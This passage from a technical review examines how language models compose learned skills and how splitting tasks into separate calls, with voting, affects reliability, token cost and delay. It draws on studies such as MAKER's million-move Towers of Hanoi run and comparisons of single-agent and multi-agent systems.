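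The difficulty of the practice problems may explain this disagreement. Yuan and colleagues' training included chains of two functions, which a model that knows both functions can probably solve sometimes. *Select and Improve* used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts, where successes may have been too rare to learn from. Experiments on strings in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) fit this explanation. On problems with four functions, direct reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy. Fine-tuning on composed examples first gave about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50%, with half as much training text in total. Fine-tuning may therefore be needed mainly when the model would otherwise almost never succeed, and easier practice problems might serve the same purpose.

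### From invented functions to open-ended problems

The string experiments give researchers control that they don't have over ordinary training data. They know every function, can remove any combination, and can check every answer. But the prompt specifies which functions to use and in which order, as in func_2(func_16(x), 3), so the model only has to carry out a plan, whereas in an open-ended problem it also has to find one.

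Countdown is a step in that direction because the model has to choose the operations itself. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) drew each solution as a tree and tracked which shapes the model learned during reinforcement learning. The model generalised to problems with more numbers and to new tree shapes, which suggests that it was reusing parts of solutions. It learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, unbalanced ones, and still had trouble when most of the operations were on the right-hand side. One possible reason is that in an expression such as 50 − (6 × (3 + 4)), a model writing from left to right has to commit to the outer operation before it has worked out the inner ones. If so, how easily a model can recombine operations it already knows depends on the shape of the problem.

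In the mathematics experiments in *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but models usually failed on problems that required two of them together. Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained on single functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on composed tasks also improves the individual skills, and recommends such training for systems that use several software tools in sequence.

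*Composition-RL* (2026) describes a way to make compound problems by joining two existing maths problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. The table compares models trained on the original problems with models trained on joined pairs. Both were tested on chains of three problems, and the scores are averages over eight attempts.

| Model size (parameters) | Trained on original problems | Trained on joined pairs |
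|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Accuracy also improved on standard maths tests, so the models learned more than the format of the chains. Joining problems makes the final reward more informative, because a model that gets the first answer wrong will usually get the last one wrong too. This should give the correct first step a high task-advantage ratio. The method is evidence that models can learn to carry results through longer calculations, but weaker evidence that they learn to divide up an unfamiliar problem, because the joined prompt still shows where one problem ends and how its answer enters the next.

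For ordinary reasoning, researchers also have to infer what the modules are. Kong and colleagues collected solutions to 643 maths problems from Qwen3-4B and from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a version trained with more reinforcement learning. A separate language model drew up a list of skills, such as setting up an equation or splitting a problem into cases, and labelled each step by skill. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 used a wider variety of two- and three-step skill sequences, which Kong and colleagues interpret as more flexible recombination.

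This is much weaker evidence than the string experiments. A model that writes longer solutions has more chances to produce different sequences, and a different list of skills could change the counts. Kong and colleagues also looked for modules in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They found some features that seemed to correspond to operations and others that seemed to control which operation came next, but they assigned these roles themselves, based on when each feature was active. With the string functions, they could remove a module from training and see what the model lost. To do the same for a skill such as splitting into cases, they would have to find every training example that uses it, including those where it has a different name or isn't named.

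## How splitting a task into separate calls affects reliability

Suppose a task takes s steps and a model performs each one correctly with probability p. If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the chain succeeds with probability p^s. At 99% accuracy per step, that is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000. A model that makes a tenth as many errors can complete a chain about ten times as long with the same chance of success. To have a 50% chance of finishing a million steps, a model could make only about one error per 1.4 million steps.

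Splitting a task into separate calls doesn't by itself make it more reliable, because the same number of steps still have to go right. But a step may be more accurate when its call includes only the information it needs, and a program can repeat a single step and compare the answers before moving on. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) combines both methods in a system called MAKER.

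### One step per call

They tested MAKER on Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575.

The model makes one move per call. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the new positions, and the program copies these, but not the model's reasoning, into the next prompt.

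The program asks the model for each move several times and counts identical replies until one has k more votes than any other. Before counting, it discards as suspect any reply that is very long or has the wrong format, a practice Meyerson and colleagues call red-flagging. The program could often repair the format, but it asks again instead because a reply in the wrong format is also more likely to contain a wrong move.

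### How the votes add up

To calculate the chance of success, Meyerson and colleagues assume that each vote goes either to the right answer, with probability p, or to a single wrong one, with probability 1 − p. Consider any sequence of votes that the right answer wins. If it contains n wrong votes, it must contain n + k right ones, so its probability is p^(n+k)(1 − p)^n. Now reverse every vote. The wrong answer wins this mirror-image sequence, which has probability (1 − p)^(n+k)p^n. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. Since the ratio is the same for every such pair, it also gives the overall odds that the right answer wins. The probability of getting one step right is therefore

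1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k),

and the probability of getting all s steps right is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

The table applies this to the 20-disk puzzle with p = 99%.

| Required lead, k | Average votes per step | Expected wrong moves in 1,048,575 | Chance of no wrong moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 10,486 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 2.04 | 107 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 3.06 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 4.08 | 0.01 | 99% |

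Raising k from 3 to 4 adds a third to the cost and makes a chain that would probably have failed almost certain to succeed. Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely, so a chain 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger to be about equally reliable. The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of s, and the total cost grows in proportion to s ln s. If the votes on each step run at the same time, the delay grows only in proportion to s.

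If each call performs m steps, the program can count two replies as the same only if all m steps match, and most long replies contain a mistake that other replies don't share. Only a share p^(m−1) of replies match either the right answer or the most likely wrong one, so for a given k the cost rises by a factor of 1/p^(m−1). At 99% accuracy per step, using 10-step calls costs 9% more than using one-step calls, 100-step calls cost 2.7 times as much, and 1,000-step calls cost about 23,000 times as much.

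This is a strong argument against very long calls, but a weak one for preferring one-step calls to ten-step calls. The formula also assumes that a call's cost is proportional to its number of steps, although every call must include the same instructions. With that overhead included, a call of several steps could easily be cheaper. However, the formula also assumes that per-step accuracy is the same in long and short calls, which favours long ones if accuracy falls as the text grows.

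Voting can correct occasional mistakes, but it makes things worse when a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If p is 40% and there is only one wrong answer, the right one wins 23% of the time with k = 3 and less than 2% with k = 10. If the wrong votes are spread over many answers, 40% can be enough for the right answer to win. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that majority voting behaves the same way. As the number of votes grows, the right answer almost always beats a given wrong answer if it is more likely, and almost always loses to it if it is less likely.

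### The million-move run

Towers of Hanoi became a prominent test in 2025, when Apple researchers reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models solved small versions but abruptly failed on larger ones. According to Cognizant (2025), whose AI lab developed MAKER, Claude 3.7 Thinking and DeepSeek R1 failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves, even with enough tokens available. Critics replied that the larger puzzles didn't test reasoning fairly. For example, a comment in *give me a reason ing model* points out that many of them would need far more than 50,000 tokens, more than the models could produce. Those models are now out of date, and they failed when a single call had to write the whole solution.

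Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated the accuracy of several models on a random sample of moves. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, because it had the lowest projected cost among the proprietary models. Its error rate was on the order of one in 1,000 and didn't rise noticeably as they added disks. With k = 3, the formula gives a 95% chance of success at a per-move accuracy of 99.64%, and a 99.9% chance at a per-move accuracy of 99.9%.

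The system made all 1,048,575 moves the puzzle required without an error, though this was one run of one puzzle. Most moves needed only the minimum three votes, and the number of undecided moves then fell exponentially with each round of voting, as the theory predicts.

However, the errors were partly correlated. If they had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the whole run. When the researchers allowed long replies and repaired bad formatting, they found many more. Red-flagging reduced the number of these shared errors. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model had made an early mistake and then kept trying to resolve it without making progress.

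Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The right move was to put disk 2 on top of disk 13. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in many replies the model read one list backwards, took disk 14 for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. Some of these replies then wrote disk 13 at the start of the list and others at the end. The program counted these as different answers, which split the votes for the same mistaken move. Both versions put a larger disk on a smaller one, but the red-flagging code didn't reject them because it checked only that each disk appeared exactly once. The right answer eventually won, and its lead kept growing when the researchers drew more samples.

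### What each call has to know

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution from insight, and their experiment tests only execution. They wrote the strategy into the prompt and decided in advance that each step would be one move. Anyone who knows the strategy can write a short program that solves the puzzle without a language model. The researchers acknowledge this and use the puzzle to study long chains, not as a practical application.

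The puzzle also has a compact state, since the next call needs only the disk positions and the previous move. The strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk to the next peg and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it, and the positions alone don't determine which type of move is due. Most tasks don't have such a convenient state. Someone checking a company's accounts may find that the hundredth transaction reverses the third, but a summary written after the third may have left out the detail that shows this.

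No summary can contain more information about a task than the text it summarises. Tran and Kiela use this principle to argue that, with the same amount of reasoning, one agent should do at least as well as several that pass summaries to each other. But Anchan and Sen (2026) point out in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* that this argument assumes a model uses a long context as well as a short one. If the model's accuracy falls as the context grows, a fresh call with an incomplete summary can do better than a single call with the full text.

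Anchan and Sen model the tradeoff between this decline and the information lost at each handoff. In their illustrative example, an agent reconciles a ledger and each transaction adds 400 tokens to its context. The chance of a mistake is about 1% at the start, 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the hundredth. Using a fresh call for each transaction keeps it near 1%, but each handoff adds a further risk of about 2%. With these numbers, one transaction per call becomes more reliable than a single long call once the ledger has 22 transactions. Splitting would never improve reliability in this model if accuracy didn't fall with length.

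They then tested the model on a real ledger task with two long-range dependencies. From measurements of a single agent and of the loss at handoffs, they predicted that five-step calls would start to succeed more often than one long call at 10 steps. The split version won at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. They didn't test lengths near 10, so the experiment confirms that splitting wins on longer ledgers but not that the change happens at 10 steps. It also covers only one task and one model.

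### Hard steps

MAKER's formula uses the same value of p for every step. An average can hide a step that the model nearly always gets wrong, and one such step is enough to make the chain fail. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested this on Checkers Jumping, in which n red and n blue pieces on a single row must swap sides by sliding and jumping. The shortest solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, each call made one move, and its prompt contained the strategy and the current position.

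The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini solved the whole puzzle in 50 runs. Voting continued until one answer led by three.

| Pieces of each colour | Moves | One step per call | With voting | With LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

These chains are thousands of times shorter than the 20-disk puzzle. Their length can't be the main problem, because with voting, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 14 pieces of each colour, none with 15, and 96% with 16. The difference came from a few hard moves where the error rate was above 50%, so voting tended to confirm the mistake. On most moves the error rate was close to zero. On Towers of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move in puzzles with up to 12 disks.

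The usual mistake was writing the new position incorrectly, not choosing the wrong move. When the board had a long run of identical red pieces, o4-mini tended to leave one out, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue piece. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the pieces might help, since each disk in Towers of Hanoi has its own number. If so, how well a task splits depends partly on how the interface represents the state, even when the interface contains the right information.

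LEAD, their alternative, gives the model some context back. The program asks for the next move several times and accepts the answer if all the replies agree. Otherwise, it has the model predict eight moves ahead, starting from the current position and from the one before it. It discards predictions that contradict moves already made, then votes on the next move. This helps because some moves are hard only when a call starts at them. GPT-5.2 got one move right half the time when it started from that position, but every time when it started two moves earlier. For the 13-piece puzzle, LEAD used 4.7 times as many tokens as voting alone. LEAD can miss a hard step if all the first replies contain the same mistake, so the researchers raised the number of first replies to 70 for GPT-5.2's longest puzzle.

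The experiment is good evidence against relying on voting alone, but it doesn't fully test MAKER, because Pushkin and Abbé left out red-flagging. They doubt red-flagging would catch consistent errors. But the typical wrong boards in their examples had one piece too many or too few, and MAKER's code for Towers of Hanoi rejects any position with a missing or extra disk. A similar check would have thrown out those boards and left the right answer with a larger share of the votes, though it wouldn't help with a wrong answer that looks valid.

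### Errors that several calls share

Even rare shared errors matter in a very long chain. Anchan and Sen give an example in which some errors affect every sample of a step, so no number of votes can remove them. To have a 95% chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle, a system could make such errors on no more than about one step in 20 million. If a single call is wrong once in 1,000 steps, fewer than one in 20,000 of its errors could be shared. MAKER succeeded because the right answer remained the most likely one even on its worst steps.

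*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which describes a similar scheme of small steps and voting, assumes that errors are independent when the calls use different random seeds. A new seed can change the model's reply, but if the model usually misreads a certain kind of position, it will usually do so with the new seed as well.

Using different models doesn't always solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the 90.5% the best model got alone. In Checkers Jumping, however, different models had trouble with largely different moves, and Pushkin and Abbé suggest that combining models could help on that task.

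Majority voting seems to be especially unsuitable for hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models from two families on 198 difficult science problems. Voting backfired on 56.6% of the problems for one family and 65.7% for the other, and agreement among the answers was a poor guide to whether they were right. The test used whole problems, and splitting them might have produced steps that the models could do. But voting on steps also requires each step to be easy enough for the model, so someone has to find a way to split the problem that achieves this.

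### How small the steps should be

The smallest possible step isn't always the easiest to get right. In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, Santos (2026) varied only how a program divided five sales tax decisions among separate language model workers. The decisions included which country's rules applied and whether the seller or the customer had to account for the tax. Santos ran 40 invented cases five times under each arrangement.

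One worker that made all five decisions was right 72% of the time, and five workers with one decision each were right 77% of the time. Two arrangements in between both reached 83%. Errors tended to begin with the choice of country when there was one worker, and at the last decision, which depends on all the others, when there were five. This fits the idea that wide tasks overload a worker and narrow ones lose information at the handoffs. But the in-between arrangements' lead over five workers was too small to meet the standard Santos had set in advance, so the results only suggest that a middle size is better.

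Santos also inserted faults. Timeouts did little harm under any arrangement, because the program could detect them and recover. A single false record in the correct format lowered accuracy under every arrangement, and most where the work was most divided. A worker that handles only a narrow part of the task may have nothing to compare a plausible but false result with. MAKER's checks on length and format wouldn't catch such a record, and neither would voting on the next step, since every vote would start from the same false information. Separately verifying the record might catch the error.

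### Who finds the division

Meyerson and colleagues leave open how to automatically find good ways to split a task, but they report a first attempt on multiplication. One kind of call splits a problem into two simpler ones and specifies how to combine the results, while others solve the parts or choose between candidate answers. With gpt-4.1-mini in every role and enough votes, the system solved all its test problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. Multiplication is a favourable case because textbooks teach ways to break it into steps, so these results don't show whether a model can find a good way to split an unfamiliar task.

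Xu and Wang (2025), in *Investigating the (De)Composition Capabilities of Large Language Models in Natural-to-Formal Language Conversion*, tried to measure decomposing and composing separately. They invented a small language for querying tables, with ten functions given meaningless names such as f0. Models saw three worked examples and then had to translate a new question into the language. Each example combined several functions, so the models had to work out what each function did. In a second version, the prompt also showed each function on its own, so the models only had to combine them.

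| Model | Combined examples only | Each function also shown alone | Errors added by having to decompose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.0% | 98.8% | 7.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 81.4% | 94.7% | 13.3 points |
| Mistral Large | 76.8% | 96.0% | 19.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74.9% | 90.7% | 15.8 points |
| DeepSeek 2.5 | 68.7% | 86.7% | 18.0 points |

All five models lost more accuracy from decomposing the examples than from composing the functions. These models are from 2024, so the pattern is more useful than the scores. "Decomposition" here means separating known solutions into their parts, which is closer to learning reusable skills than to planning. In both versions, the models also had to turn the new question into a chain of functions, and they did this well once they knew the functions. However, the wording of each question largely determined the chain, so the test doesn't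 show that they could plan a task whose steps aren't in the question.

In *An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) use the structure of the problem to decide how to divide it, instead of asking a model. Their method, ACONIC, first expresses a task as variables and constraints. In one example, Alice has to meet Bob and Charlie separately. She and Charlie are free in the morning and the afternoon, but Bob is free only in the afternoon. The variables record who attends which slot, and the constraints require each meeting to be in a slot when both people are free and prevent anyone from attending two meetings at once.

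ACONIC draws a graph in which each variable is a point and a line joins any two variables that appear in the same constraint. It then groups the points into overlapping sets, called bags, and arranges the bags in a tree. Every constraint has to fit inside some bag, and all the bags that contain a given variable have to be connected in the tree. The aim is to make the largest bag as small as possible. That smallest possible size, minus one, is the graph's treewidth, which measures how far the problem can be divided. If each variable is linked only to the next one in a sequence, bags of two are enough, and the treewidth is 1 however long the sequence is. If every variable is linked to every other, they all have to go in one bag and the problem can't be divided this way.

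The variables that two neighbouring bags share are their interface. If each bag satisfies its own constraints and neighbouring bags agree on their shared variables, their answers combine into a solution to the whole task. But even a correctly divided task may not be solved in a single pass, because a valid answer for one bag can leave no valid answer for another. A call that arranged Charlie's meeting first might pick the afternoon, which suits Alice and Charlie but leaves no time for Bob. The program would then have to go back and choose another slot, unless the first call had passed on every possible slot instead of just one.

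Zhou and colleagues tested ACONIC on SAT-Bench, a set of logic problems written as stories. Showing the model only the conditions in the relevant bag, rather than all of them, raised the completion rate from 49.3% to 58.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 21.5% to 36.5% for Llama 3 70B. On Spider, a benchmark that asks for database queries, ACONIC's accuracy was 56.1%, compared with 50.7% for Tree of Thoughts, a method that has a model explore several partial solutions.

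The improvements suggest that dividing a task by its dependencies can help, but the tests left out the hardest part of working out how to divide it. SAT-Bench supplies the formal constraints behind each story, and a database already records how its tables are linked. Once a problem is in this form, ordinary software can often solve it directly, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge for both benchmarks. The method would be more useful for tasks that mix formal constraints with judgement, but those tasks are also the hardest to write down completely.

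Systems for mathematical research now let a model propose how to divide a problem and revise the division when the proof fails. In *QED* (2026), one agent draws up a graph of intermediate claims and another writes the proof. If the proof fails, a third decides whether to repair it, change the plan or start again with a new division. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) tells its planning model to choose substantial subproblems and avoid "tiny bookkeeping steps", the opposite of MAKER's rule. This makes sense when nobody knows the steps in advance, because a plan with a thousand tiny steps would commit the system to details it hasn't worked out.

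*A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026) describes how an AI agent helped write a proof that a computer could check. The agent could prove a clearly stated lemma and split one that was too large, but a mathematician still judged where to divide the proof, which of several equivalent routes the existing library of proofs could support, and when to abandon a route. The paper covers one system at one time, and it predicts that newer systems will improve fastest at this kind of judgement.

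## What decomposition costs in tokens and time

A system that plans a division, tries it and revises it uses tokens at every stage. For a task split into separate calls, the total is

T = P + Σ aᵢ(cᵢ + wᵢ) + R,

where P is the cost of planning and R is the cost of combining the results. For sub-function i, each attempt reads cᵢ tokens and writes wᵢ, and the system makes aᵢ attempts on average. A single chain of thought reads the question once and does its planning and combining as it writes.

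Planning takes no tokens or time at run time if a person has fixed the steps in advance. As Yang and colleagues point out, a fixed plan also makes the results less variable, but it can't adapt to an unusual question.

Repeated context can easily use more tokens than the reasoning. Suppose a task has 500 tokens of instructions and ten steps, each of which produces 100 tokens. With a chain of thought, the model reads 500 tokens and writes 1,000, for a total of 1,500. Ten separate calls that each receive the instructions and the previous result use 6,900. If each call receives all the earlier results, the total is 10,500, and the repeated text grows with the square of the number of steps. The price may rise less steeply than the token count, because providers usually charge less for input than for output.

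Separate calls can use fewer tokens than a single chain of thought once retries are counted. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) discusses a measure called cost of pass, which is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. If a check catches every mistake and uses no tokens itself, a program with separate calls repeats only the step that failed, while a failed chain of thought has to start again. In the ten-step example with the narrow interface, the expected total is 6,900/p tokens for separate calls and 1,500/p¹⁰ for the chain, where p is the per-step accuracy. At 90% accuracy, that is about 7,700 tokens against 4,300, and separate calls use fewer tokens only when accuracy falls below about 84%. Without a reliable check, the program needs some other protection against mistakes, such as MAKER's voting, whose total token use grows slightly faster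 than the number of steps.

### Total tokens and delay

Generating tokens usually takes a model much longer than reading them, because each new token needs another forward pass. When calls can run in parallel, the delay depends on the longest chain of calls in which each must wait for the one before it.

The Titanic question from earlier requires two independent lookups and then a subtraction. The table uses invented numbers for this example and assumes each call takes half a second to start, then generates 50 tokens a second.

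| Call | Tokens read | Tokens written | Has to wait for | Finishes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 200 | 50 | Nothing | 1.5 seconds |
| Time of the collision | 250 | 250 | Plan | 7 seconds |
| Time of the sinking | 250 | 250 | Plan | 7 seconds |
| Subtraction | 300 | 100 | Both lookups | 9.5 seconds |

The four calls use 1,650 tokens. A single call that reads 200 tokens and writes the same lookups and subtraction uses 800 tokens and takes 12.5 seconds. Splitting the task roughly doubles the tokens and cuts the delay by about a quarter. If the program ran the lookups one after the other, the four calls would take 15 seconds, longer than the single call.

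The saving also depends on how evenly the work divides. If one lookup needed 450 tokens and the other 50, the split version would take 13.5 seconds, and the single call would be faster. With ten equal lookups, the single call would take 52.5 seconds. The split version would take 9.5 seconds plus a little extra time to write a longer plan.

Studies need to state which kind of time they report. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a framework for comparing language model systems fairly, distinguishes the summed time of all calls from the elapsed time along the longest path. In the Titanic example, these are 15 and 9.5 seconds.

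### When the extra tokens pay

*Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) measured the tokens and calls that different kinds of decomposition use, but not the elapsed time. Its main experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 without built-in extended reasoning.

The study compared direct answers with five methods. Chain of thought and plan-and-solve each use one model call, but in plan-and-solve the model writes a plan before the solution. ReAct alternates between choosing a subtask and carrying it out. Plan-and-execute lists the subtasks first, then makes a separate call for each. Its graph version also records which subtasks depend on each other, so independent ones can run in parallel.

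On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, chain of thought scored 93.17% with an average of 396 tokens, while plan-and-execute scored 92.34% with 2,443. Splitting these problems used about six times as many tokens and didn't improve accuracy. But the graph method did better than chain of thought when the model had to write a story that included the answers to five trivia questions. Its stories included 64.34% of the right answers on average over five runs, compared with 49.58% for chain of thought.

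The table shows the scores that Liu and colleagues report alongside their token counts. These scores differ slightly from the five-run averages. Average tokens per problem are in brackets. The last column is their own method, which chooses among the other methods.

| Task | Chain of thought | Plan-and-execute, list | Plan-and-execute, graph | Select-Then-Decompose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.2 (396) | 92.3 (2,443) | 90.7 (1,943) | 93.6 (517) |
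| MATH, hard competition problems | 50.7 (890) | 52.1 (10,521) | 48.1 (4,330) | 52.4 (2,560) |
| HumanEval, short programs | 86.3 (725) | 83.2 (7,887) | 84.0 (3,857) | 88.6 (846) |
| Story with 5 trivia answers | 49.8 (591) | 62.8 (8,630) | 64.6 (3,432) | 59.2 (2,903) |
| Story with 10 trivia answers | 51.2 (816) | 54.2 (18,784) | 64.1 (6,596) | 55.7 (1,462) |
| HotpotQA, questions about supplied texts | 63.0 (1,467) | 63.2 (8,255) | 65.5 (6,600) | 65.3 (1,640) |

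The trivia questions are independent, so a graph suits them better than a list. With ten questions, the graph method made half as many calls as the list method, used about a third as many tokens, and scored ten points higher. On MATH, the list method beat chain of thought by 1.4 points but used about 9,600 more tokens per problem, or roughly 700,000 extra tokens for each additional problem solved.

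On HotpotQA, the graph method used far more tokens than a direct answer, mostly because it repeated context. A direct answer used 1,349 tokens, nearly all of them for the question and its supporting texts. The graph method made an average of four calls and included the question and texts in each one, which accounts for roughly 5,400 of its 6,600 tokens. An interface that sent each call only the relevant passage could avoid much of this repetition, but something would have to find that passage first.

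### How the selection step works

Liu and colleagues use these differences to choose a method for each question. Their prompt describes the available methods and instructs the model to consider whether the task has clear steps, whether it may need several attempts or corrections, and whether it involves gathering information or exploring different views. The model then chooses a method and gives its reasons. After the system has used that method, the model rates its confidence in the answer from 0 to 1.

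The system accepts any answer rated at least 0.7. Otherwise it tries a direct answer, then a randomly chosen single-call method, then a randomly chosen multi-call method, up to a limit on attempts. About 85% of final answers came from direct or single-call methods.

On HumanEval, the full system scored 88.55% and used 846 tokens per problem. Starting with a random method lowered the score to 87.19% and raised token use to 2,782, so choosing the first method well mainly saved tokens. Removing the confidence check saved only 93 tokens and lowered the score to 85.98%.

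No other method was both cheaper and more accurate than Select-Then-Decompose on any of these benchmarks. But it often didn't split problems when splitting would have helped. On the stories with ten trivia answers, it scored 8.4 points lower than always using the graph. Liu and colleagues wrote the selection prompt after seeing how the methods did on these benchmarks, and chose the 0.7 threshold using the trivia task. On DROP, a reading test they hadn't used for either, the system scored 74.3%, compared with 72.4% for chain of thought and 75.3% for plan-and-execute with a list.

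### Small models for easy steps

Dividing a task also lets you use different models for different parts. Liu and colleagues tested all nine pairings of planner and executor on MATH, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. A larger executor raised accuracy much more than a larger planner did, and enlarging both gave about the same improvement as enlarging only the executor. Versions trained for extended reasoning were better executors at every size. As planners, they produced fewer badly formatted plans at the two smaller sizes but more at the largest.

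Liu and colleagues therefore recommend a strong executor and a planner that can follow basic instructions. However, their executor receives the original question along with its subtask, so a strong one may be able to solve the problem despite a poor plan. An executor that received only the subtask would be less able to make up for a poor plan, so plan quality would probably matter more.

Using a small model for planning may not save much either. Suppose a large model costs 20 times as much per token as a small one. Planning uses 250 of the 1,650 tokens in the Titanic example, so moving it to the small model cuts the bill by about 14%, and the split version still costs more than a single call to the large model. Moving both lookups instead cuts the bill by 58%, making the split version 12% cheaper than the single call. Even if the small model got each lookup right only half the time, and retried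 whenever a free check caught a mistake, the split version would still be slightly cheaper on average.

The saving therefore depends on finding execution steps easy enough for a small model. MAKER did this with Towers of Hanoi moves, but many tasks are harder to divide this way. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 with a vote over five answers reliably beat elaborate systems built from the older GPT-4o, while using less than half as many tokens.

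### Code as a sub-function

Some steps don't need a language model. To check ten million numbers in a chain of thought, a model would have to write something about each one. A program can do it with a loop of a few dozen tokens, and the loop stays about the same length if the range grows to a billion. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) uses examples like this to compare written reasoning with reasoning that can call a Python interpreter.

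Solving n linear equations in n unknowns is another example. Writing out every operation of the usual method takes a number of tokens proportional to n³, whereas calling a numerical library takes one line. Lin and Xu conclude that for any token budget, some problems are too large to work through in text but small enough to solve with code. A model with an interpreter can still reason in text, so by their definition it can carry out every strategy a text-only model can, and more.

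But only the instructions take a constant number of tokens. Lin and Xu's budget also counts the prompt and everything that passes between the model and the tool. A system of 1,000 equations has a million coefficients, so the model can't copy them into its program without using many tokens. The program saves tokens only if it can read the data from a file or generate it from a rule, and if the result is short. The program also takes time to run, even if a processor does each operation far faster than a model could write it.

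Replacing a sub-function with code is therefore most useful when a large computation has a small interface. A person or the model must also know an algorithm and write it correctly. Lin and Xu report that, in their experiments on competition mathematics, the interpreter helped even on problems that depended more on insight than on calculation. So it can be useful beyond long loops, though the case for saving tokens is strongest there.

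### Comparisons at equal budgets

Liu and colleagues' comparisons don't show whether decomposition or the extra tokens helped. With the tokens used for one plan-and-execute answer on GSM8K, a system could write six chains of thought and take the most frequent answer. Recent studies try to separate these effects. They usually call each model worker an agent, and their multi-agent systems include ones where agents debate or vote as well as ones that divide a task into subtasks.

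*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares one agent with several multi-agent systems under the same limit on thinking tokens. The limit doesn't count prompts or final answers. The paper tests four reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-30B, on two sets of multi-step questions. The table shows average accuracy.

| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Subtasks in sequence | Subtasks in parallel | Debate |
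|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

The multi-agent systems did better at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela point out that this leaves too little room for useful reasoning. From 500 tokens up, the single agent had the highest average. The limits were caps, and the single agent often used fewer tokens. On one set of questions with a cap of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote roughly half as much visible reasoning when it worked as a single agent as when it worked through subtasks in sequence. Prompts didn't count toward the caps, so the comparison also left out the tokens used by repeated context, which would have put the multi-agent systems further behind. Parallel subtasks might still be worthwhile for someone who needs a fast answer, but Tran and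 Kiela didn't measure delay.

They also damaged the text that the model received. Working through subtasks in sequence beat the single agent when they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, which fits Anchan and Sen's objection that a single agent may not use its context well. But the single agent stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences instead.

Dividing information among several calls can use far more tokens and give worse answers if one call could have read all of it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of Llama 3.1 8B different parts of the evidence for choosing among four candidates. After three rounds of debate, they chose correctly 18.2% of the time, worse than guessing, and used 23,604 tokens. A single call with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens. In 94% of cases, at least one agent left out evidence that it had and another agent lacked.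 The model is small and older, and the task is artificial, but a better interface between the agents would have had to pass on that evidence.

He also reviewed nine published studies. Multi-agent systems scored on average 4.2 percentage points below baselines that sampled several answers or had a matching resource limit. In 53 of the 123 cases where a multi-agent system beat a single direct attempt, it did not beat a sampled baseline. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, and the review includes Tran and Kiela's results, so the average isn't an independent estimate of how often such systems help.

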